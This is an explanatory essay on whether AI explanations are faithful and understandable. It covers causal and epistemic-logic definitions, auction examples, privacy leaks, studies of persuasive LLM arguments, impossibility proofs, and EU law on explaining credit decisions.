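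The definition represents an observer's knowledge as the set of situations the observer considers possible. A fact explains the shattering to that observer if it meets four conditions.

1. In every situation the observer considers possible where the fact holds and the bottle shatters, some part of the fact is at least part of a cause.
2. Making the fact true would shatter the bottle in every situation the observer considers possible.
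3. No part of the fact would be enough by itself.
4. The observer considers the fact possible but doesn't already know it.

The same broken bottle then has different explanations for different observers.

| What the observer knows | What explains the shattering |
|---|---|
| Either Suzy threw alone, or both threw and one rock arrived first | "Both threw" |
| Both threw and one rock arrived first | Not "both threw", which is old news |
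| Two rocks would arrive together, but not who threw | "Suzy threw" or "Billy threw" |

The observer in the top row can't tell from "Suzy threw" whether her throw broke the bottle, because Billy's rock may have arrived first. The observer in the middle row can still learn something from "Suzy's rock hit the bottle".

The observer affects which causes are worth mentioning but not what the causes are, so the definition is compatible with treating faithfulness as independent of the reader. But the definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. If Suzy threw alone, an observer who is unsure whether Suzy or Billy threw could count "Billy threw" as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl note that a truth condition is easy to add. A refusal letter needs that condition, since otherwise any false reason the applicant thought possible might qualify.

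### The requirement, symbol by symbol

Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, get truth by asking for knowledge. They build on epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, in which an agent knows a claim if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. The actual situation is always one of these, so nobody can know something false. Their main requirement, Internal Causal Explainability (ICE), is

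□ ( ψ → ∃X. Kₐ ( X ⇝ ψ ) ), with causes drawn from Act(a).

| Symbol | Meaning | For a refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| □ | At every moment of every possible run of the system | On every application, at any time |
| ψ → | If the outcome ψ occurs, then | If the lender refuses |
| ∃X | There is some X such that | There is some fact such that |
| Kₐ | Agent a knows that, because it is true in every run that has looked the same to a so far | The applicant can tell from the letter and everything else they have seen that |
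| X ⇝ ψ | X is the cause of ψ | This fact caused the refusal |
| Act(a) | The cause concerns only a's own actions, with everyone else's held fixed | It concerns what the applicant did or could have done |

The formula puts ∃X before Kₐ, so one particular X must be the cause in every run that looks the same to the agent. With the order reversed, the agent would only have to know that some cause exists, which is trivial. Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, give the example of a hiring system that never shows applicants what the recruiter wanted. Rejected applicants know that they should have done something differently, but not what. In another version, applicants see the recruiter's preferences after each decision. This makes them no more able to get the job, but those who are rejected know why.

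A refused applicant with high debt and a low income may know that the lender bases its decision on only one of these, but not which one. A bare refusal is the same whichever factor caused it, so a system that gives no reason fails ICE. A system that gives income as the reason in every letter also fails, because its letters are the same even when debt was the cause. A system that states the real reason passes.

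### A Dutch auction

Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate ICE with a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer starts with a high price and lowers it step by step until somebody bids. The first bidder wins, and if several tie for first, the system may choose any of them.

In the example, nobody bids at step 1. Bidder 2 bids at step 2, and Bidders 1 and 3 bid at step 3, which is too late. Bidder 1 wants to know what would have won. If the others' bids had stayed the same, a bid from Bidder 1 at step 1 would have won outright, and a bid at step 2 would have tied with Bidder 2 and might have won. Bidder 1 therefore lost because it did not bid at step 1 or step 2.

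In the blind version of the auction, Bidder 1 sees only their own bids, their own result and whether the auction is open. They would have seen the same things if Bidder 2 had bid at step 1. In that case, a bid by Bidder 1 at step 2 would have been too late, and the cause of the loss would have been not bidding at step 1. Because the two runs look the same to Bidder 1 but have different causes, Bidder 1 cannot know the cause, and the auction fails ICE.

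In the public version, everyone sees every bid. Bidder 1 sees that the first bid came at step 2 and can work out which earlier bids could have won. If Bidder 1 ties for the first bid and loses, Bidder 1 could not have done better and knows it. Under the formula, knowing this counts as knowing the cause, much as Lewis counted "just coincidence" as information.

The third version keeps the bids secret but sends everyone a message when the first bid arrives, without naming the bidder. Bidder 1 needs only the time of that bid to know the cause of the loss, which is the same whether the bid came from Bidder 2, Bidder 3 or both. This version passes ICE while revealing much less than the public version.

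Bidder 1 doesn't learn every kind of cause from the message. Finkbeiner and colleagues define two further requirements. External Causal Explainability requires that the agent can know a cause among the other agents' actions, and Full Causal Explainability requires that it can know one among all agents' actions. A system that meets the full requirement also meets the other two. A losing bidder in the third version knows when they should have bid but not whose bid won, so that version meets neither the external nor the full requirement.

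| Version | Knows own part in the loss | Knows others' part | Knows everyone's part | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | No | Yes |
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Message at first bid | Yes | No | No | Only with three or more bidders |

### Checking a system automatically

Finkbeiner and colleagues produced these verdicts with a program that takes a requirement and a finite model of the system. The model lists the possible states, the steps between them, and what each agent can do and observe. The program checks whether every possible run meets the requirement, including runs that go on forever. This method, called model checking, is exhaustive, unlike an intervention test, which samples particular cases.

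The hard part is checking "there is some X", because X can be any set of action sequences, and no algorithm can check every formula in a logic that allows unrestricted claims about such sets. But under the logic's definition of cause, an outcome has exactly one cause at any given moment, so the program doesn't have to search for X. It checks whether the cause is the same in all the runs that look the same to the agent, by confirming that each action sequence belongs either to all of those runs' causes or to none of them.

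Every check on auctions with two to five bidders took less than 11 seconds. The largest system in the experiments, a coin game with 12 players, had 4,096 transitions between states. For requirements like ICE, the running time grows polynomially with the size of the system, but the system grows exponentially with the number of agents.

An early version of the paper claimed that the method was correct for every formula in the logic. The authors later found a formula for which the method wrongly reports that a system passes, and now claim correctness only for a restricted set of formulas. That set includes all the requirements described here.

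### When a reason gives somebody else away

A message that reveals a cause to one agent can reveal another agent's conduct. Finkbeiner and colleagues write the privacy requirement for Bidder 2 in the same logic:

□ ¬K₁(b₂),

which means that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding. In the message version this fails when there are only two bidders. If Bidder 1 hasn't bid and the message arrives, the bid must have come from Bidder 2. With a third bidder, it could have come from either of the others.

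The formula doesn't stop Bidder 1 from knowing that Bidder 2 has not bid, although Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the aim as keeping Bidder 1 from knowing whether Bidder 2 bids. While the auction is open and no message has arrived, everyone knows that nobody has taken the current price. Bidder 1 therefore learns that Bidder 2 passed up every higher price, which a commercial rival might like to know. Keeping this secret permanently would be incompatible with ICE, because a loser who knows when the first bid came also knows that nobody bid earlier.

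The test also counts a breach only when an agent becomes certain. Suppose there are three bidders, and each of Bidder 1's rivals independently has a 10 percent chance of bidding at a given price. If Bidder 1 doesn't bid and the message arrives, Bidder 1's estimate of the chance that Bidder 2 has bid should rise from 10 to 53 percent. The auction still passes, although a measure of information in bits would detect the leak.

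Two simple games show how closely explanation and privacy can be linked. In rock paper scissors, a player who sees only their own move and the result can work out the opponent's move after any loss, and so knows which move would have won. A popular variant adds a well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock then cannot tell whether scissors or paper would have won, because the opponent could have chosen either paper or the well. The extra move makes the game fail ICE, but it also adds some privacy, because a player who wins or loses can no longer be sure that the opponent chose rock.

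In the coin game, every player chooses heads or tails, and they all win if all the coins match. With more than two players, someone who knows only their own choice and that they lost can't tell whether switching would have won the game. Telling a player when their coin was the only mismatch solves this, so the game then passes ICE with any number of players. But it also reveals to that player what everybody else chose. Unlike adding bidders to the auction, adding players to this game doesn't restore privacy.

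Ordinary explanations can leak information in the same way. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a job applicant who learns that the employer rejected them for asking for too much pay. If the employer accepts a very similar application, the rejected applicant can infer something about the accepted applicant's salary.

People whose data trained a model are also at risk. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, for example to find out whether someone's record was in the training data or to reconstruct private inputs. They found that no family of explanations is always unsafe and no defence always works, so a lender has to examine what each recipient could infer from the explanation it sends, whatever its type.

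### An agent who misses nothing

ICE requires that the agent be in a position to know the cause, which is weaker than requiring that they know it. In this logic an agent knows everything that follows from what they have observed, an idealisation called logical omniscience. The agent also remembers every observation, keeps count of the steps and knows every way the system could behave.

In this logic, two agents who observe the same things therefore know the same things. If an accountant and a toddler receive the same refusal letter, both count as knowing that debt caused the refusal. A lender could replace the letter with a complete printout of its model's weights and still meet the requirement, because the cause follows from the weights and the application, no matter how long the applicant has to work it out. Of the failures on Lewis's list, ICE rules out false beliefs about the cause, but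 not information that the recipient cannot take in or does not believe.

A modeller can correct for some of this by removing from an agent's observations whatever that agent cannot read, such as a letter in a foreign language. This works less well for someone who can read every sentence but would need an hour to combine them, because the logic does not represent the time that reasoning takes. Timed tests with real readers, and measures such as V-information that limit the observer's methods, are better suited to that problem.

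The logic also doesn't account for what words ordinarily mean. The lender that swaps its two reasons blames income for refusals based on debt, and debt for refusals based on income. It passes ICE even though all its letters are false, because the logic's agent knows about the swap. An assessor therefore still has to check that the explanations are faithful in their ordinary sense.

### Systems too large to model

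The algorithm needs a finite model of the system, and nobody has a usable one for a large neural network. Even a short application form is a challenge, because thirty yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion different sets of answers, while the largest system that Finkbeiner and colleagues tested had 4,096 transitions. They expect their approach to suit decision trees and other models with a readable structure better than black boxes.

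A developer could still model the procedure around a network. For a lender, the model might include the possible reasons for refusal, the letter each one triggers, and who receives it, and represent the network only as a box that selects a reason. The check could then find two reasons that produce the same letter, or a letter that reveals a co-applicant's debts. But it would depend on the assumption that the selected reason caused the network's decision, which only intervention tests on the network itself can support.

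## Decide what to do when faithfulness and usefulness conflict

When an assessor tests a lender's letters both by intervention and with readers, the letters may pass one test and fail the other. The right response depends on which test they fail.

| Intervention tests | Reader tests | Example | Characteristic sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | "Refused for high debt", for an applicant choosing between paying off debt and a second job | Changing the debt reverses the decision, and readers choose correctly more often than people with a bare refusal | Use it, and repeat both tests when the model or the audience changes |
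| Pass | Fail | "Field 7 above threshold", for the same applicant | Changing field 7 reverses the decision, but readers do no better than people with a bare refusal | Translate it, or find a better-equipped reader |
| Fail | Pass | "Refused for low income", for an adviser who forecasts decisions | Forecasts are good on ordinary applications and bad where debt and income point to opposite decisions | Keep it for forecasting, and label it as a forecast |
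| Fail | Fail | A reason picked at random | Changing the stated factor does nothing and readers learn nothing, though they may rate the letter highly | Withdraw it |

A letter's row in the table depends on its reader. For an applicant who wants a refusal reversed, "refused for low income" belongs in the last row. Results on both tests come in degrees, so the assessor has to set pass marks in advance. The results can also conflict because the lender retrained its model between the two tests, in which case the readers may have studied letters about a model that the lender no longer uses.

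### Faithful but unusable

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) treats understandability and faithfulness as independent. A radiologist wants to know whether an AI's diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and even an accurate list of influential pixels doesn't tell them that.

One remedy is to translate technical explanations into ordinary sentences suited to the reader's expertise, which Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest language models could do. They warn that a translation can leave things out, read too much into the original or invent causes. Suppose a technical report says that debt added 0.8 to an applicant's risk score. "Your debts suggest that you are struggling to pay your bills" is easier to read, but the model did not calculate whether the applicant was struggling. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting the prompt, fixing the structure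 of the output and adding a verification step. A translated explanation also needs its own intervention test, as a shortened one does.

The other remedy is to find someone who can use the original explanation. An applicant can take a technical report to a debt adviser, and an ombudsman can hire an engineer. These experts may need access to the model as well as skill. Orgad and colleagues note that most methods for studying a model's internals need its weights, which the owners of proprietary models often keep private.

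### Useful but unfaithful

The debt adviser can keep using the income letters to make forecasts as long as debt and income agree for 90 percent of applicants. If an advertising campaign brought in well-paid people with large debts and agreement fell to 60 percent, the adviser's accuracy would also fall to 60 percent, even though the model had not changed.

Other uses of the letters fail because they depend on knowing what the model would do if something changed, which a correlation among past applicants doesn't show. If an engineer believes the letters and deletes the income field to stop the model penalising low earners, every decision will stay the same. An applicant can prove that the lender recorded their salary wrongly, but the lender will correct the record and still refuse the application.

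The lender can keep the useful part by rewording it as "Most people we refuse have low incomes." This is true, and it helps the adviser just as much without claiming that income caused any refusal. It belongs in a published summary of the lender's decisions, because an applicant who saw it in a refusal letter would probably read it as the reason.

### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

An explanation that fails both tests can still convince people. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured how much a language model's arguments shift people's judgement of everyday situations. They took 50 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer for each question. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer.

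People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each combination, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those in an earlier study without arguments.

| Argument shown | Correct answers, Social IQA | Wrong answers, Social IQA | Correct answers, CommonsenseQA | Wrong answers, CommonsenseQA |
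|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues for an obvious answer, people infer that it may not be so obvious. Without arguments, correct answers were rated 1.8 points higher than wrong ones in one collection and 1.9 points higher in the other. When every answer came with an argument in its favour, the gap shrank to about 1.0 in both. Even then, wrong answers averaged below 3, the rating for "plausible".

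In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they trusted an AI's answers to exam-style questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each person saw 10 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, all with supporting explanations. The researchers deliberately made the explanations of wrong answers persuasive. People said they based about 65 percent of their ratings on the explanation. Those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When people relied on their own knowledge, their ratings averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

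The near-tie is less alarming than it looks, because someone who spots an error will probably credit their own knowledge. The ratings that people attributed to the explanation therefore came disproportionately from those who had spotted no error. An average of 4.5 is also only just above the middle of the scale. Even so, people who have only the explanation to rely on seem unable to tell good answers from bad.

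Herrewijnen and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people find self-explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. But in both studies, the researchers chose the answer and a language model argued for it, so the model was not explaining how it had reached its own answer. The results probably carry over to self-explanations, which are equally fluent, but neither study tested that.

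Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied a situation closer to ordinary use, in which people judged whether a language model's answers were correct without being able to check them. The model's written reasoning, summaries of that reasoning and explanations written after the answer could all make wrong answers harder to spot. Explanations that gave both the merits and the faults of an answer produced the least false trust, and people who read them still judged answers accurately. Such explanations may have a drawback, because in Palta and colleagues' study, presenting arguments for and against an answer together made correct answers seem less plausible.

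An explanation can be faithful even when the model's decision is wrong. Suppose a clerk types an applicant's debt of $5,200 as $52,000 and the model refuses the loan. The explanation "Refused because you owe $52,000" gives the true cause of the refusal and lets the applicant see the mistake. When explanations are tested on readers, the test should therefore include some wrong outputs and count how many readers accept them.

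### Can an explanation be complete?

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet four conditions at once, so a lender may not be able to avoid all these problems by describing its model completely.

- The environment is complex, meaning that no short program produces the correct outputs from the inputs.
- The system performs well, meaning that it gives the correct outputs a high probability.
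- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, meaning that a program can calculate from it the probability of every possible output, to any precision.

Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so Suzuki and Wang use the shortness of an explanation as a substitute. A short explanation may still be baffling, but nobody can interpret one that is too long to read. They estimate that a person reading English around the clock would read about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading the weights of a language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, would take seven years.

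Their inequality is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c.

Here Q(y | x) is the probability the system gives the correct output y for the input x, so the first term is the surprisal of the correct output, in bits. The explanation e describes how the system responds to x. It has |e| characters, each of which takes at most L bits to store. C(y | x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the output, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces y when given x. The constant c is the same for every system, input and output. The inequality means that the surprisal plus the length of the explanation in bits can't be much less than the complexity of the correct output. Averaging both sides over all the cases the system meets gives the result for a whole environment.

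The proof turns the explanation into part of a program.

1. A completely faithful explanation fixes the probability of every output.
2. Given those probabilities, a standard method called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding assigns each output a code word, with shorter ones for likelier outputs. The correct output's code word is about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits long.
3. A fixed decoding program can recover y from x, the explanation and the code word.
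4. The decoder, explanation and code word therefore make up a program that produces y, and no such program can be shorter than C(y | x).

The term with the second logarithm pays for marking where the explanation ends and the code word begins.

Suppose the correct output is always the same string of a million random digits, each 0 or 1. If a system always prints that string, the string's surprise under the system is zero, but a complete explanation of the system has to contain the string, which takes about 143,000 characters at 7 bits each. The sentence "It tosses a coin a million times" completely explains a different system, but the correct string's surprise under that system is a million bits. A system in between can have a shorter explanation with more surprise, or a longer one with less, but it can't make both the explanation's length and the surprise small.

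### What the proof leaves open

The complexity of an output can't be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the output and print it. A loan decision is a single yes or no, so the inequality barely constrains its explanation. For a one-page answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than a page. It constrains an explanation of the whole system more if we treat thousands of inputs as one long input and all the correct answers as one long output.

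It is also uncertain whether real environments are complex in this sense. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Suzuki and Wang call the complexity of tasks such as conversation a hypothesis. Their evidence is that nobody managed to generate good text before large language models, which suggests that no short program does it well. That is reasonable evidence about conversation, but it doesn't apply to lending.

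The theorem covers a system's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives to which inputs. Suzuki and Wang point out that it extends to internal states if one counts them as part of the output. But the theorem applies only to complete explanations, and they leave the limits on partial ones to future work. A partial explanation such as "With less debt, you would have been accepted" describes one applicant and one change, and it can be exactly true of a network with billions of parameters.

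Suzuki and Wang sensibly recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. But they go too far when they tell institutions to plan on the premise that explanations "will continue to be unfaithful", because they prove only that short explanations of some systems will be incomplete. A letter that gives a true reason for a decision and leaves the rest of the model undescribed is incomplete, but it isn't false in the way that a letter citing income would be if the decision was based on debt.

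In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the system, and its error as how far its outputs differ from the system's. Rao proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition of complexity as the length of the shortest description, since a shorter program that matched the system everywhere would itself be that description.

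Rao's framework covers partial explanations because it concerns the smallest error an explanation can achieve at each level of complexity. Explanations that hold only for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than those that cover all inputs. For systems whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, the complexity needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Rao also argues that no regulator can demand unrestricted capability, interpretable explanations and negligible error all at once.

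A large network can have a short, faithful explanation. For example, a network with a billion parameters that has learned to refuse applicants with high debt computes a very simple function, which one sentence can describe without error.

### Simple models or simplified explanations?

Rao shows that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong about it. One response is to make the model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Rudin recommends this for high-stakes decisions and disputes that it usually reduces accuracy. Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. This is consistent with Suzuki and Wang's theorem, because if a few rules predict who will repay a loan, the environment is simple, and one model can be accurate, short and a completely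 faithful explanation of itself. Rudin's advice is harder to follow for conversation or translation, where no simple model performs nearly as well as the best complex ones.

Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simplified explanations of complex models against the usual objection that they only rationalise, because they come from a second model that works differently from the one being explained. Fleisher argues that science relies on models that misrepresent their subject and still help people understand it. For example, physicists explain why a heated gas presses harder on its container by treating the molecules as points that don't attract one another. Real molecules have size and do attract one another, but this barely affects the result at ordinary pressures.

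The comparison with the physicists' gas works only if the omitted factors make little difference. A lender's network might use debt and 40 minor factors. If changing the minor factors rarely alters a decision, "Refused for high debt" is a similar simplification. "Refused for low income" doesn't simplify the model, because income has no effect on its decisions. Intervention tests can distinguish the two explanations, so we can accept idealisation and still require faithfulness.

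Physicists also know when their simplification fails, for instance at very high pressure, but applicants usually don't know when an explanation fails. If debt causes 97 percent of the network's refusals, an explanation that always cites debt gives 300 of every 10,000 refused applicants a false reason, and none of them can tell. That error rate is acceptable for someone studying the lender's policy, but not for an applicant deciding whether to sell a car to clear a debt.

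Rudin has the better case when a simple model performs as well as a complex one, because the lender then gains nothing by using a model that its explanation doesn't fully match. When a complex model makes better decisions, the lender can test each simplified reason before sending it. If the reason is high debt, for example, the lender can lower the applicant's debt in the model and see whether the refusal becomes an acceptance. If it doesn't, the letter needs a different reason.

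### Judge explanations by the actions they enable

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if its findings about a model guide decisions that serve some purpose outside interpretability research. Work is more actionable the more precisely it specifies an action and the better its experiments show that the action helps.

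The proposal addresses a real weakness, which is that researchers often compare their methods only with one another. Orgad and colleagues want comparisons with ordinary alternatives. They cite the benchmark AxBench, on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. They don't want to stop exploratory research and accept that some findings become useful only later.

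Their criteria depend on the kind of action. For explanations used to change a model, the criteria include faithfulness, which researchers should check by intervening on the components that an explanation identifies. For explanations that help people use a model, the criteria are better performance at the task, understandability and stability across similar cases. The debt adviser's income letters meet all three because they improve the forecasts, are easy to read and never vary. Explanations that help people use a model should also be faithful, at least when the person wants to contest or change a decision.

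Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that actionability depends on faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They add that a faithful explanation may still be too technical to act on. Yet they also describe self-explanations as "questionably faithful" and potentially "highly actionable", which seems to contradict their claim that actionability depends on faithfulness.

The two claims are easier to reconcile if the need for faithfulness depends on what people use the explanation for. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. A model might set out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor, who can check that evidence against the patient's records regardless of why the model mentioned it. Faithfulness matters little for this purpose, but the text then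 serves as advice about the patient rather than an explanation of the model. To repair the model or contest its decision, people need its actual causes. The adviser's forecasts are another exception to the need for faithfulness, though a fragile one. Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiments but suggest some, such as measuring whether explanations improve accuracy and reduce harmful decisions to override the AI.

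Such an experiment has to specify which actions count. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about mock AI systems that recommended drug doses or course placements. They catalogued 60 actions and 12 kinds of information that participants wanted in order to take them. A designer can use the catalogue to state in advance which information should lead to which action, and test whether it does.

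Some of the actions, such as calling a pharmacist, are easy to observe, but others are changes of mind. When asked what they would do with information about the variables a model had used, one doctor said they would trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb". If greater trust counts as success, the persuasive explanations of wrong answers in Fan and colleagues' study succeeded. An assessor should therefore score whether the action was right. For the refusal letter, that means counting acceptances among applicants who reapply, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation. If an applicant acted on the letter by taking a second job and was refused again, the assessor would count the letter as having failed.

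## Meet legal duties to explain

EU law may require a lender to explain why it refused someone credit. The law rarely uses the words "explainability" and "interpretability", but its duties cover both. The explanation has to match what the AI system did, and the person who receives it has to be able to understand it.

### A refused phone contract

The EU Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy.

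CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires this for automated decisions. The company had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight when it calculated her score. It went to court and argued that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 a federal court found that this information did not enable her to understand the score.

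The ruling became final, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce it because it considered that the company had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the good score would not have explained the refusal.

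The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

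### "Actually applied"

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It argued mainly from the purpose of that right, which is to help someone who faces a decision made solely by automated means to give their point of view and contest the decision. They can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for it.

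The explanation must also come in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", so a complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A formula can be perfectly faithful, but few phone customers could work out from it why they were refused. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

The judges compared translations of "meaningful" in the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise usefulness, the Romanian one relevance, and the Spanish and Polish ones importance, while the English and German words can suggest both intelligibility and value. The Court treated these senses as complementary, and their combined meaning is close to the 2018 definition of interpretability.

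| Part of the judgment | Faithfulness | What the person can understand |
|---|---|---|
| The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" | Yes | |
| It must explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the result it gave CK | Yes | |
| The explanation must be concise and intelligible | | Yes |
| A formula alone is not enough | | Yes |
| The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used | Yes | Yes |
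| The company may satisfy the duty by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result | Yes | Yes |

The Court left the option in the last row to the Vienna court. It is a good option because a lender can check such a statement by intervention and an applicant can act on it.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must enable CK to check that the decision was based on what the company told her. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or create a separate right to test the explanation. It replied that the right to check the accuracy of one's personal data comes from the general right of access. CK is entitled to a true explanation, but she may have to trust that it is true unless an authority or a court examines it.

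The judgment also leaves open how much knowledge the explanation can assume in its reader. The GDPR calls for particular care with information for children but does not otherwise distinguish between readers, so a lender still has to decide what level of knowledge to write for.

### Trade secrets

If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

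This arrangement suits the different needs of examiners and people subject to decisions. An authority could use the formula to test whether the stated reason is true, while the customer receives a sentence or two in plain language. The Court asked the authority only to weigh interests, but the GDPR separately entitles authorities to all the information they need for their work.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so the Vienna court still had to decide what CK should receive. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote about it to the trade association for financial service providers.

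### Two articles of the AI Act

The right that CK relied on covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it. But if a loan officer weighs the score against other evidence and makes their own decision, the GDPR right may not apply. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with special duties for "high-risk" systems, applies to some of those cases.

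| | Article 13 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The provider, which develops the system | The deployer, which uses it, such as a lender |
| To whom | The deployer | A person whom the decision affects |
| What | Enough about the system for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately | The system's role in the decision procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
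| When | Before use, in the design and the instructions | After a decision, if the person asks |
| Standard | Information must be "correct" and "comprehensible to deployers", among other things | Explanations must be "clear and meaningful" |
| Scope | All high-risk systems | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |

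Article 13 covers both properties fairly openly, since "correct" concerns whether the information is true and "comprehensible to deployers" specifies who must understand it. Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied", although an account of reasons that played no part in a decision would hardly explain it. Its wording also leaves room for an unhelpful answer. A lender might reply that its loan officer relied mainly on a credit score of 36, without saying what lowered the score. Lawyers can argue over whether the causes of a score are among the "main elements of the decision".

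The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended *Article 113* to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among these systems. For systems that are high-risk because of product safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

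FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 except for provisions with their own dates, so Article 86, in Chapter IX, appears to apply already. A lender that buys its model could therefore owe applicants an explanation 16 months before the seller owes the lender the information needed to give it. The lender would do well to require that information in the purchase contract.

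But a lender has two decent arguments that Article 86 doesn't bind it yet. First, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Second, the Act exempts high-risk systems in use before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, and SRD Rechtsanwälte report that the Omnibus moved this cut-off to the new deadlines. Read literally, the exemption would cover a credit model in service today. The counterargument is that legislators postponed particular sections but not Article 86. Until a court settles this, a refused applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR, if the decision was automated.

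### Four principles from NIST

Official guidance separates the two properties more clearly than the legislation does. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, sets out voluntary principles.

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, whether or not they are correct or intelligible.
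- **Meaningful.** The intended recipient understands the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough. A bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple should reply that it found no bird.

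"Explanation accuracy" is close to faithfulness, and "meaningful" is close to interpretability. Phillips and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy the first two principles with an explanation that is intelligible but false. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer is right. What counts as meaningful depends on the recipient and may change over time.

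Their treatment of short explanations is less satisfactory. They suggest that "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" might score low on accuracy because it doesn't say why forecasters issued the warning, and they want accuracy measures to allow for brevity. But the warning is incomplete, not false, so measuring truth and completeness separately would be safer.

Phillips and colleagues also note that a counterfactual explanation, such as "with less debt you would have been accepted", can protect intellectual property such as trade secrets because it need not reveal a system's inner workings. They warn elsewhere that someone who combines many explanations may be able to reconstruct those workings. For example, a competitor who collected thousands of a lender's explanations to applicants could probably find its debt limit.

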